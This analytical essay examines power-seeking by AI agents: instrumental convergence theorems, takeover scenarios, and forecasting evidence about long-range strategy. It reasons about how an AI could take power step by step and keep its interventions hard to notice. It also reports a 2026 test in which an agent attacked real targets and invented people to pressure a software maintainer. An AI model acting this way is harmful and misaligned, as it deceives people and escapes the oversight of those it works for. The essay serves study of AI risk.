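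A plan that relies on feedback needs access to the system for as long as the system remains unstable. If the controller in the first example loses contact when the error is 1.25 mm, the error can exceed a metre within nine seconds. In the same discussion, a reader suggested that if an AI had to keep intervening to influence someone with a chaotic mind, that person might be able to end its influence just by going on a nature retreat.

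Each intervention also gives others a chance to notice. If every measurement or push has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a secret plan, 100 of them together have a 63 percent chance of exposing it. Even the vibrating pendulum, which needs no sensor, has a motor that must keep running, and anyone nearby could hear it and switch it off.

These traces may be hard to recognize. The pushes that hold a chaotic system on an orbit can be tiny, and a company that messages its customers every day will not attract attention by sending one more message. An agent may also need only temporary access, if it can move the system into a state that stays stable without further help. For example, a person rolling a ball over a hill can stop pushing once it drops into a hollow on the other side.

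## Power-seeking in agents with limited foresight

An agent that steers by feedback needs energy, equipment and continued access to whatever it is steering, whether its goal is to make paperclips or to keep a greenhouse warm. The argument from instrumental convergence is that most agents find many of the same means useful, even when their goals differ. If those means include power over people, even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to seek that power.

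### What the agent has to predict

Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. It also includes keeping one's current goals, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. Later writers grouped most of the list under "power".

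Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, such as money, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

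Money helps agents realize most goals, whether or not they foresee that it will. To pursue money for this reason, an agent has to notice that it would help and judge that getting it is worth the effort. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help with Gallow's own aims, but that Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is not worth the time it would take and the attempt might fail.

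The judgement about cost can be rough. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it carries on as it is and 0.6 if it gains control of a second factory, but a failed attempt would leave it with 0. If the chance of failure is p, the attempt is worthwhile when

0.6 × (1 − p) > 0.5

This holds when p is below about 17 percent. If the true risk is 5 percent, an agent that estimates it at 15 percent still makes the right choice. An accurate estimate matters only when the risk is close to the threshold.

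An agent might seek power without calculating that power would help it achieve its goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI systems that come to value survival and resources because these led to higher scores during training. Turner also answers the objection that computational complexity would stop an AI from gaining power, pointing out that human conquerors gained great power without exactly solving hard problems such as planning supply lines.

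Catastrophic goal pursuit is much harder to establish. Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI would pursue power catastrophically only if it valued power more than everything else it cared about. Whether it could succeed is a separate question that depends on much longer predictions.

### A mathematical definition of power

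Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the argument into mathematical form. Their agent moves through a finite set of states and receives a reward in each one. Its power in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from now on if it acted perfectly, with a reward t steps away weighted by γᵗ. E is the average over the agent's possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change it, and the factor at the front converts the total into an average per step.

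Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is switched off for good stays in one state forever, so its power is ½. A machine that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues show that most goals favour power by swapping rewards between states. If the best plan for a goal ends in shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and some other final state makes it best to stay on and go to that other state. When the agent could settle in many other states, each goal that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most possible reward functions make it best to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few resemble the game's real scoring system.

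This result is for an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. A simple case shows what happens with a shorter horizon. One action leads to a dead end, and another leads through a corridor to a choice of three places to stay. If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that the corridor is better is

(1 − γ) × ½ + γ × ¾

An agent that looks only one step ahead has a γ of 0 and is equally likely to go either way. With a γ of 0.65, roughly the three-step horizon that suited Jiang and colleagues' agents, the chance of choosing the corridor is 66 percent. With an unlimited horizon it is 75 percent, so a three-step horizon weakens the tendency but doesn't remove it.

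Even a perfect agent sometimes does better by choosing an action that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to a power of ⅔, but the second is optimal for twice as many randomly chosen goals.

The theorems also assume that the agent knows exactly how its environment works, can always tell which state it is in, and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues accepted that real tasks and trained systems rarely meet these conditions. They expected their main conclusions to generalize, but said they had not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

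### Agents that do not optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. In its main example, Pac-Man can end up with an apple, a cherry or a ghost, which kills him. These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways.

The table shows how often three kinds of agent survive. The maximizer picks the best ending. The error-prone agent picks each ending with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that ending's utility, so it usually picks a good one. The satisficer picks at random among the endings with a utility of at least 3.

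| Utility of apple, cherry, ghost | Maximizer | Error-prone agent | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |

Averaged over the six orders, every one of these agents survives two thirds of the time. An agent that picks an ending at random survives just as often, and so does one that always picks the worst ending. The figure is two thirds only because two of the three endings require survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this result for many decision rules. Roughly, if staying alive offers n times as many endings as dying, at least n times as many goals will lead the agent to stay alive as to die.

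The tendency therefore does not depend on how well an agent chooses between endings. But all these agents can bring about whichever ending they choose, which requires foresight. Turner and Tadepalli note that driving to a random destination is very different from turning a steering wheel at random.

Their second example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward placed outside that room could have led it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explored much better and could respond to rewards throughout the level. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable training methods will generally make it easier to redirect an agent towards new outcomes, including those that require power. On this view, today's weaker agents stay harmless partly because they cannot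 find out how to gain power, whatever their goals.

### Power as a set of possible odds

Both sets of theorems depend on details such as how an environment divides into states. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an agent's power more generally, as the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney then asks what an expected-utility maximizer would choose if its goals were random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

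If one position offers every distribution that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the set of available distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, since a living agent can do nothing and get much the same result as a dead one. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it.

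Few real choices are this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions by relabelling their outcomes. Suppose one position lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, and a second gives it an even chance of C or D. If C and D are relabelled as A and B, the first position offers everything the second does and more, so it gives the agent more power. A randomly chosen agent is more likely to prefer the first position, but an agent that prefers both C and D to A and B will choose the second.

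Even this method cannot rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent has two options:

- **Rule one out:** the agent eliminates any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
- **Boost one:** the agent raises any one outcome to a 25 percent chance, and the other nine get 8.3 percent each.

An agent that likes nine of ten outcomes equally and hates the tenth has an expected utility of 1 if it rules out one outcome and 0.92 if it makes one more likely. For an agent that likes only one of the ten, the figures are 0.11 and 0.25. Which option a random agent would choose therefore depends on whether agents that like few outcomes are more common than agents that like most of them, and the assumption that goals are random does not determine which are more common.

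The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of an AI with strong rivals, for which seeking power would consume resources and be dangerous.

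The idealization matters most for absolute power. An agent that cannot tell which actions lead to an outcome cannot bring it about with certainty, unless it can correct its mistakes along the way.

### How poor prediction reduces power

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent with no clue has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever it does. If it gets a signal that is right with probability q, it can follow the signal, choose the other door, or mix the two, so it can make its chance of winning anything from 1 − q to q.

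When q is 0.9, the range is 10 to 90 percent. At 0.55 it is 45 to 55 percent, and at 0.5 it is a single point, 50 percent. The agent can open the same doors in every case, but it has less power in Tarsney's sense when its information is worse.

Poor prediction can also change which action gives the agent more power. Turner and colleagues observe that everyone is able to pick the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. They describe an agent that can go left or right and then press one of an enormous number of buttons:

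- **On the left**, half the buttons lead to one final state and half to another.
- **On the right**, there are three final states, but two of them have only one button each. All the other buttons lead to the third.

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a perfect agent has a power of ⅔ on the left and ¾ on the right, so it would gain power by going right. An agent that cannot find the two rare buttons on the right still has ⅔ on the left but only ½ on the right, so it gains power by going left. Similarly, a bounded AI may gain more from money or computing power, which it knows how to use, than from a sophisticated laboratory that it doesn't know how to use.

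### When it pays to wait

In the two-door example, suppose the prize is worth 1 and waiting for the signal reduces the agent's payoff by c. Choosing a door immediately is worth 0.5 on average, and waiting is worth q − c.

| Accuracy of the signal, q | Cost of waiting, c | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Wait |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Choose now |

At this cost, waiting is worthwhile only if the signal is more than 60 percent accurate.

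The answer also depends on what the agent already knows. If it is 85 percent sure which door hides the prize, choosing now is worth 0.85. Waiting for the 90 percent signal is worth only 0.8, so it should not wait. An agent that knows less can therefore have more reason to keep its options open. It may also have more reason to collect resources with many uses, because it cannot tell what it will need.

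Keeping options open helps an agent with limited foresight only if it can use what it learns later. A ship's captain cannot predict a month ahead which of two ports will have a storm, but will probably know two days ahead. The freedom to change course is useful only if the captain can wait until then to commit and both ports are still within reach. The agent must also be able to work out what the new information implies before it has to act.

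Uncertainty can also make an agent more cautious about seeking power. An AI that tries to take control and fails could lose its access, its resources or its existence. If it expects to understand its position better later, it may do better to wait, provided the opportunity will still be there.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow accepts that power would often be useful, but doubts that an agent with random desires would usually pursue it. He shows that in a one-off decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more actions, random desires are slightly more likely to favour actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, the probabilities of being favoured are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

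The reason is that averaging makes an uncertain action less extreme. An action with one certain result can turn out to be exactly what the agent wants or exactly what it hates. An action with ten equally likely results usually mixes things it likes with things it dislikes, so it is rarely the best on the list. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by

√(P₁² + P₂² + … )

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible results. This is 1 for a certain result and about 0.32 for ten equally likely ones.

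Limited foresight makes an agent less likely to choose elaborate plans. The worse the agent is at predicting, the more possible outcomes it sees for any long plan to gain power, and the less likely it is to rank that plan first.

When decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds that agents also tend to keep their desires and to prefer actions that allow more choices later. The second tendency resembles power-seeking, but it can put the agent in danger. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because many more plans begin with playing than with stopping. In a discussion of the paper, Gallow accepted that the preference for more choices can conflict with the preference for leaving less to chance, and did not know which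 would generally be stronger.

The roulette result depends on Gallow letting the agent value surviving one round quite differently from surviving two. A paperclip maximizer would not care about this difference. If it could make the same number of paperclips after any game it survived, each round would only multiply its expected total by five sixths. It could expect 83 percent as many paperclips from playing one round as from the safe option, and 69 percent from playing two.

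Gallow replies that real agents might care about how things happen, and that we should not assume otherwise about an alien intelligence. This is a fair point about random desires, but developers often train AI agents to achieve results. If the agents' goals are mainly about results, the usual argument for seeking survival applies to them. The one-off decisions also leave out much of the reason to gather resources, which is that resources help with many later choices.

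### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems by Turner and colleagues wrongly rely on the number of states available to an agent. In Thorstad's example, engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Engineers could then make AI safe just by adding more states to Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see that all these states are much the same, in which case their number is a poor guide to what it will do.

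This is a strong objection to counting states and to Tarsney's comparisons that relabel outcomes, but it does not affect his simplest comparison. An agent that stays active can usually count sheep too, so Dreamland gives the agent no new possibilities, however many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad also objects that swapping rewards does not show which goals an AI will have. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that does not make harm likely. Similarly, most rearrangements of an AI's goals might favour avoiding shutdown even if its training makes those goals very unlikely.

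Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that this may be difficult. Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be alarming. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, so Thorstad is right that the theorems cannot supply that probability. How likely a trained system is to seek power depends on its training, and researchers have to study real systems to find out.

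Thorstad cited the language model GPT-4o as evidence that training can produce good goals. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, the model refused and explained why this would be wrong. Its answer shows that it could recognize a terrible plan when someone described one, but is weaker evidence of how a model would act while pursuing a difficult task.

### A case from 2026

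In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and turned off the usual safeguards. TechSpot reported that AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Some agents acted against real targets outside the simulation. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

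In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. According to the AISI report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people.

One case is enough to prove that a present-day model can use harmful and deceptive means that nobody told it to use. The model did not need to predict far ahead, since it could try something, see how people responded and try again. But the case only weakly supports instrumental convergence. Attacks were already part of the model's task, which was to hack into systems, and it was looking for access that would help with that task, not for lasting power.

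The case also doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, where models have safeguards and most tasks don't involve hacking. Constellation Research notes AISI's warning that the incident should be "interpreted with caution and nuance". In a review that did not cover the AISI tests, Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts and checked 9.2 million of them more closely. It found the four incidents it already knew about, all from cybersecurity tests, and no others as serious.

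## Long-range strategy and the case for AI takeover

In some stories of AI takeover, the AI succeeds through foresight alone. AI Impacts describes one in which people talk to an AI they keep in a box. The AI says something that makes one of them use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they see. This starts a sequence of events that no human could understand, ending with nanofactories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this sort of argument "ridiculous" because some event in the sequence will depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence can predict.

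Such a chain would be fragile even without chaos. If a plan has 20 steps and the AI predicts each one correctly 90 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 12 percent of the time. At a chaotic step, the AI might have to guess among thousands of possible results. But Heninger and Johnson add that few people's worries about AI depend on this scenario.

### Taking power one step at a time

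An AI could also earn money, run more copies of itself, gain access to important computer systems, or develop better technology than its rivals. None of these requires a long forecast, because the AI can use feedback control, checking that each step worked before starting the next. If the AI in the example can try each step up to three times, with a 90 percent chance of success each time, its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 12 to 98 percent.

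Some steps allow no retry. An AI that tried and failed to disable a country's army would probably not get a second chance.

Taking power in steps still requires some strategy. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) gives the examples of setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories in secret. Such projects take years and involve many people who react to one another. Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would be much better than people at planning them.

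### A human boss with AI engineers

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software development and much of science. For the sake of argument, they also accept that someone could build a successful AI with long-term goals. But they claim that such an AI would not have an overwhelming advantage over people who have their own AI.

They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge, writing a working program and choosing shares for next week are short-term goals, because others can evaluate the result on its own merits. Devising a strategy to maximize a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident the strategy is good until the company has carried it out.

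Suppose a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competes with a firm that consists entirely of AI. The engineers are equally good, so the all-AI firm has an advantage only if its chief executive is better at long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman think this advantage would be small, because extra intelligence adds little beyond the prediction horizon, where no forecast beats a simple rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters should skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and work on the ones in between.

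The human chief executive can also use an AI adviser's ideas, provided the adviser can explain them. For example, a person can understand the advice to sell a product at a loss to gain market share, and can check it against results. An AI chief executive would be better only if its best strategies had no such explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after searching a huge tree of replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a company's board would follow one blindly.

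Takeover would therefore require that, in several important fields, only AI with long-term goals is powerful. Barak and Edelman give further reasons to doubt this. Researchers may be able to extract short-term tools from a long-term system. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it, so people could use a system's work without being as capable as the system.

Another reason is that AIs are hard to train on long tasks. Suppose an AI learns by trial and error and gets a reward only at the end of a task. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI finishes a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts, so it rarely gets feedback. Barak and Edelman expected developers to rely on short-term training objectives instead, and argued that these would not reliably produce long-term goals. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word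 of human text. To maximize its accuracy over a whole passage, it could write "blah" again and again, because after ten repetitions the next word is easy to predict. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

The point about training has weakened since 2022. Barak and Edelman wrote that learning from rewards had achieved little outside games and simple settings, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the method's recent success with language models and applies it to forecasting world events. Barak and Edelman's comparison also depends on people having short-term AI that is as good as their opponent's and works for them.

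Chess is also an awkward example for them, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since programs improved sharply with AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything.

### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their argument with a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance tests. The scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

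| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

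Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about three standard deviations above the average. The heads of the largest firms score less than one standard deviation above it. Given how much companies pay these leaders, Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that the companies are wrong not to hire cleverer people.

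The scores are weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select students largely by academic ability, while voters and company boards also look for charisma, experience and connections. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would explain the data, even if every leader would do better with more intelligence. An AI might not face the same trade-off.

The business leaders' scores also suggest the opposite. They rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, and the head of a larger firm has to deal with more people and probably plan further ahead. It is also unclear which jobs have long horizons. One reader of the essay replied that mathematicians may follow a research programme for decades, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

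Even a perfect study of this kind would cover only the range of human ability, so it could not show how well a system far outside that range would lead a company.

### Headroom above human ability

AI Impacts uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human skill at a task and the best possible skill. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has a lot. Predicting a pinball's path after many bounces has none, because nobody can do it at all.

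Heninger and Johnson agree that chaos reduces headroom, but they think Barak and Edelman go too far. Each addition to an agent's intelligence may still help at longer range, even if it helps less. Rules of thumb also take skill to discover and apply, and people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

A small advantage can also add up. Suppose two firms make a series of equally important yes-or-no decisions, and one is right 55 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. After 100 decisions, the better firm has about a 74 percent chance of having made more correct ones. After 1,000, the chance is about 99 percent. This assumes that the decisions are independent and that no single mistake ruins a firm. A contest that depends on one or two big decisions would be much closer to a coin toss.

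Another reader objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. The objection is a fair reply to a claim that takeover is impossible, but it does not show that a workable strategy exists, or that an AI could tell it apart from the many that only look good. Defenders also do not need to foresee the whole strategy if they can interrupt one of its steps.

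The broadest reply to the argument from chaos is that it proves too much. If plans need predictions, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, then it seems that nobody should be able to carry out ambitious plans. But people have built cities and flown to the Moon by finding the predictable parts of the world and controlling some of the unpredictable ones. An AI could do much better unless people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, which is hard to believe for anyone who expects science to keep advancing.

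This objection defeats the claim that chaos alone prevents takeover. Barak and Edelman's argument partly survives because it compares two planners in the same chaotic world and doesn't claim that planning is useless. But it still depends on the assumption that long-range strategy in particular has little room for improvement.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is one part of strategy that researchers can measure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will probably not become meaningfully better than people at geopolitical forecasting or mass persuasion, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of the same name. In an interview with the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan said that people may already have reached the "ceiling of performance" in some tasks, and predicted that AI would not become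 much better than human professionals in most tasks.

The forecasting website Metaculus tests this by giving AI systems, or bots, the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, for example, one question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the professionals' combined forecasts. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

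| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference between professionals and bots is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in spring. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

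Bots have done well in open contests too. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they were close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the results are public. In August 2026 a bot led that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places.

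Results from ForecastBench, another long-running test, are more disputed. Its organizers compare AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranks above them on questions from prediction websites and markets, which often require judgement about unusual events.

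Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. An AI might also be copying the market. When the organizers showed GPT-4.5 market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results are better evidence, because both teams answer the same new questions each season.

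Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI has matched professional forecasters but not surpassed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already false or soon to be. Their persuasion prediction does look doubtful, because AI has already beaten elite debaters at changing people's minds.

### Forecasts at different distances

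Barak and Edelman's argument concerns plans that last for years, while all the Metaculus questions resolve within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but that those with known answers are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), which covers shorter periods, tested three models at different points between when a question opened and when it was resolved. They were right about 62 to 65 percent of the time early on, and 77 to 80 percent of the time one day before the answer was known. Forecasting is harder further in advance, but this does not show whether better forecasters lose their advantage.

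Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models with the prices on a prediction market, where people bet real money on events. They used 150 yes-or-no questions and asked for forecasts at five points in each market's life. They measured each forecaster's average squared error, known as the Brier score, and calculated

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive score means the model beat the market. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, scored +0.17 just after the markets opened, −0.14 halfway through and −0.83 just before they closed. Four of the ten models beat the market at the start, and none did at the end.

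The models did best against the market when the outcome was furthest away, but this is weak evidence against Barak and Edelman, who predict the opposite. Few people have usually traded in a newly opened market, so its price is easier to beat. Near the end, the market's error is probably very small, so even a slightly larger error by the model gives a bad ratio between the two. Half of the markets also lasted 89 days or less, whereas testing Barak and Edelman's claim would require comparing strong forecasters with a simple baseline over several years.

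There is a little evidence on how well people forecast over that kind of period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in various fields about risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Perhaps expertise and forecasting skill help equally over periods of up to three years, or neither helps much.

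### Long tasks and simulated businesses

An AI can also work on something for a long time without looking far ahead. Translating a thousand-page novel takes months, but the translator rarely has to think about more than the current chapter. By contrast, someone can sign a thirty-year mortgage in an hour, even though whether it is a good idea depends on the next thirty years.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks about an hour long, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models can do much longer tasks. This is progress in execution, because a day-long task can consist of many short steps, each with a test that shows whether it worked. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7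 finished the video game Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps. The game shows the result of each step immediately, and a player can usually retry a lost battle.

Simulated businesses come closer to Barak and Edelman's example. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with about $840 for the one person tested. But every model failed badly in some runs. Some models forgot their orders or misread delivery dates, then drifted into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered.

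These failures were mostly failures to stay organized. The manager of a vending machine sees each day's sales and can adjust the next order, so even a year of good results requires only a few weeks of foresight. The simulation also had no competitors trying to outwit the manager. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an AI could choose a company's strategy for the next decade. It is better evidence about the step-by-step routes to power, which depend more on staying organized over a long period than on predicting far ahead.

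### How high the ceiling might be

There must be some limit on how well anyone can forecast social events, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* notes that nobody yet knows what it is. Daniel Reeves argues that it may be low. In a 2010 study, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football games and 6 percent on films' box-office revenue.

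In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest whose result was certain. Smart forecasters in the football study beat a 50 percent guess by 0.04 on the Brier scale, while professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, beat it by 0.13.

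Alexander makes three rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster could be, using analogies to earlier advances in forecasting and to chess, where programs can now beat the best people despite starting about two and a half pawns behind. If a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible forecaster would give it 54, 56 or 62 percent on average, depending on the estimate. Alexander calls the calculations napkin math, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at 70 percent.

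An improvement of four points sounds tiny, but it could be worth a lot. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives either 64 or 36 percent on every question where the market says 50. The outcome it favours happens 64 percent of the time, so the average probability it gives to what actually happens is

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

A forecaster who averages only 54 percent could therefore pick the right side almost two-thirds of the time on questions where the market price is no better than a coin toss. That is a bigger advantage than the better firm had in the earlier example.

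### Telling a ceiling from continued gains

The Metaculus results fit both views, since AI would reach the level of the best people whether or not it then stopped improving. Other findings could help distinguish between the views.

| Test | Ceiling near human level | Continued gains |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against professionals on the same new questions | AI levels off slightly above the best people | AI's lead keeps growing |
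| Averaging the forecasts of several strong systems | Little improvement, because they already nearly agree | Clear improvement |
| Questions that take years to resolve | Better models lose their lead over simple baselines | Better models keep some of their lead |
| A person with an AI adviser against an AI alone | The person keeps up | The person makes the team worse, as in chess |

The first test could mislead, because AI scores might level off when a training method reaches its limit, even if better predictions are possible. If systems built in different ways leveled off at similar scores, that would be better evidence of a limit on prediction itself.

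The models in Lee and colleagues' study were far from agreement. Averaging the two that worked best together reduced the best single model's shortfall against the market by 40 percent, though the pair still lost overall. Market prices also left room for improvement. When the market was near 50 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed by more than 20 points, Claude was closer to the truth in 81 percent of 68 cases. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error. Half the markets had less than about $35,000 of trading, so larger markets may be harder to beat.

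The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would help with the first test. The third test takes much longer, since a ten-year question asked in 2026 will not have an answer until 2036.

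## Whether limited agents behave like maximizers

An AI could match the best human forecasters without pursuing any goal to extremes. The fear of a paperclip maximizer depends on the further claim that capable agents tend to become expected-utility maximizers. The main argument for this claim is that any other kind of agent will sometimes needlessly give up things it values.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay $1 to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea. A trader sells it juice for the tea and $1, then coffee for the juice and $1, then tea for the coffee and $1. The agent now has the tea it started with and is $3 poorer, and the trader can begin again.

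Philosophers call this a money pump. The coherence argument combines money pumps with a representation theorem. In the version by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
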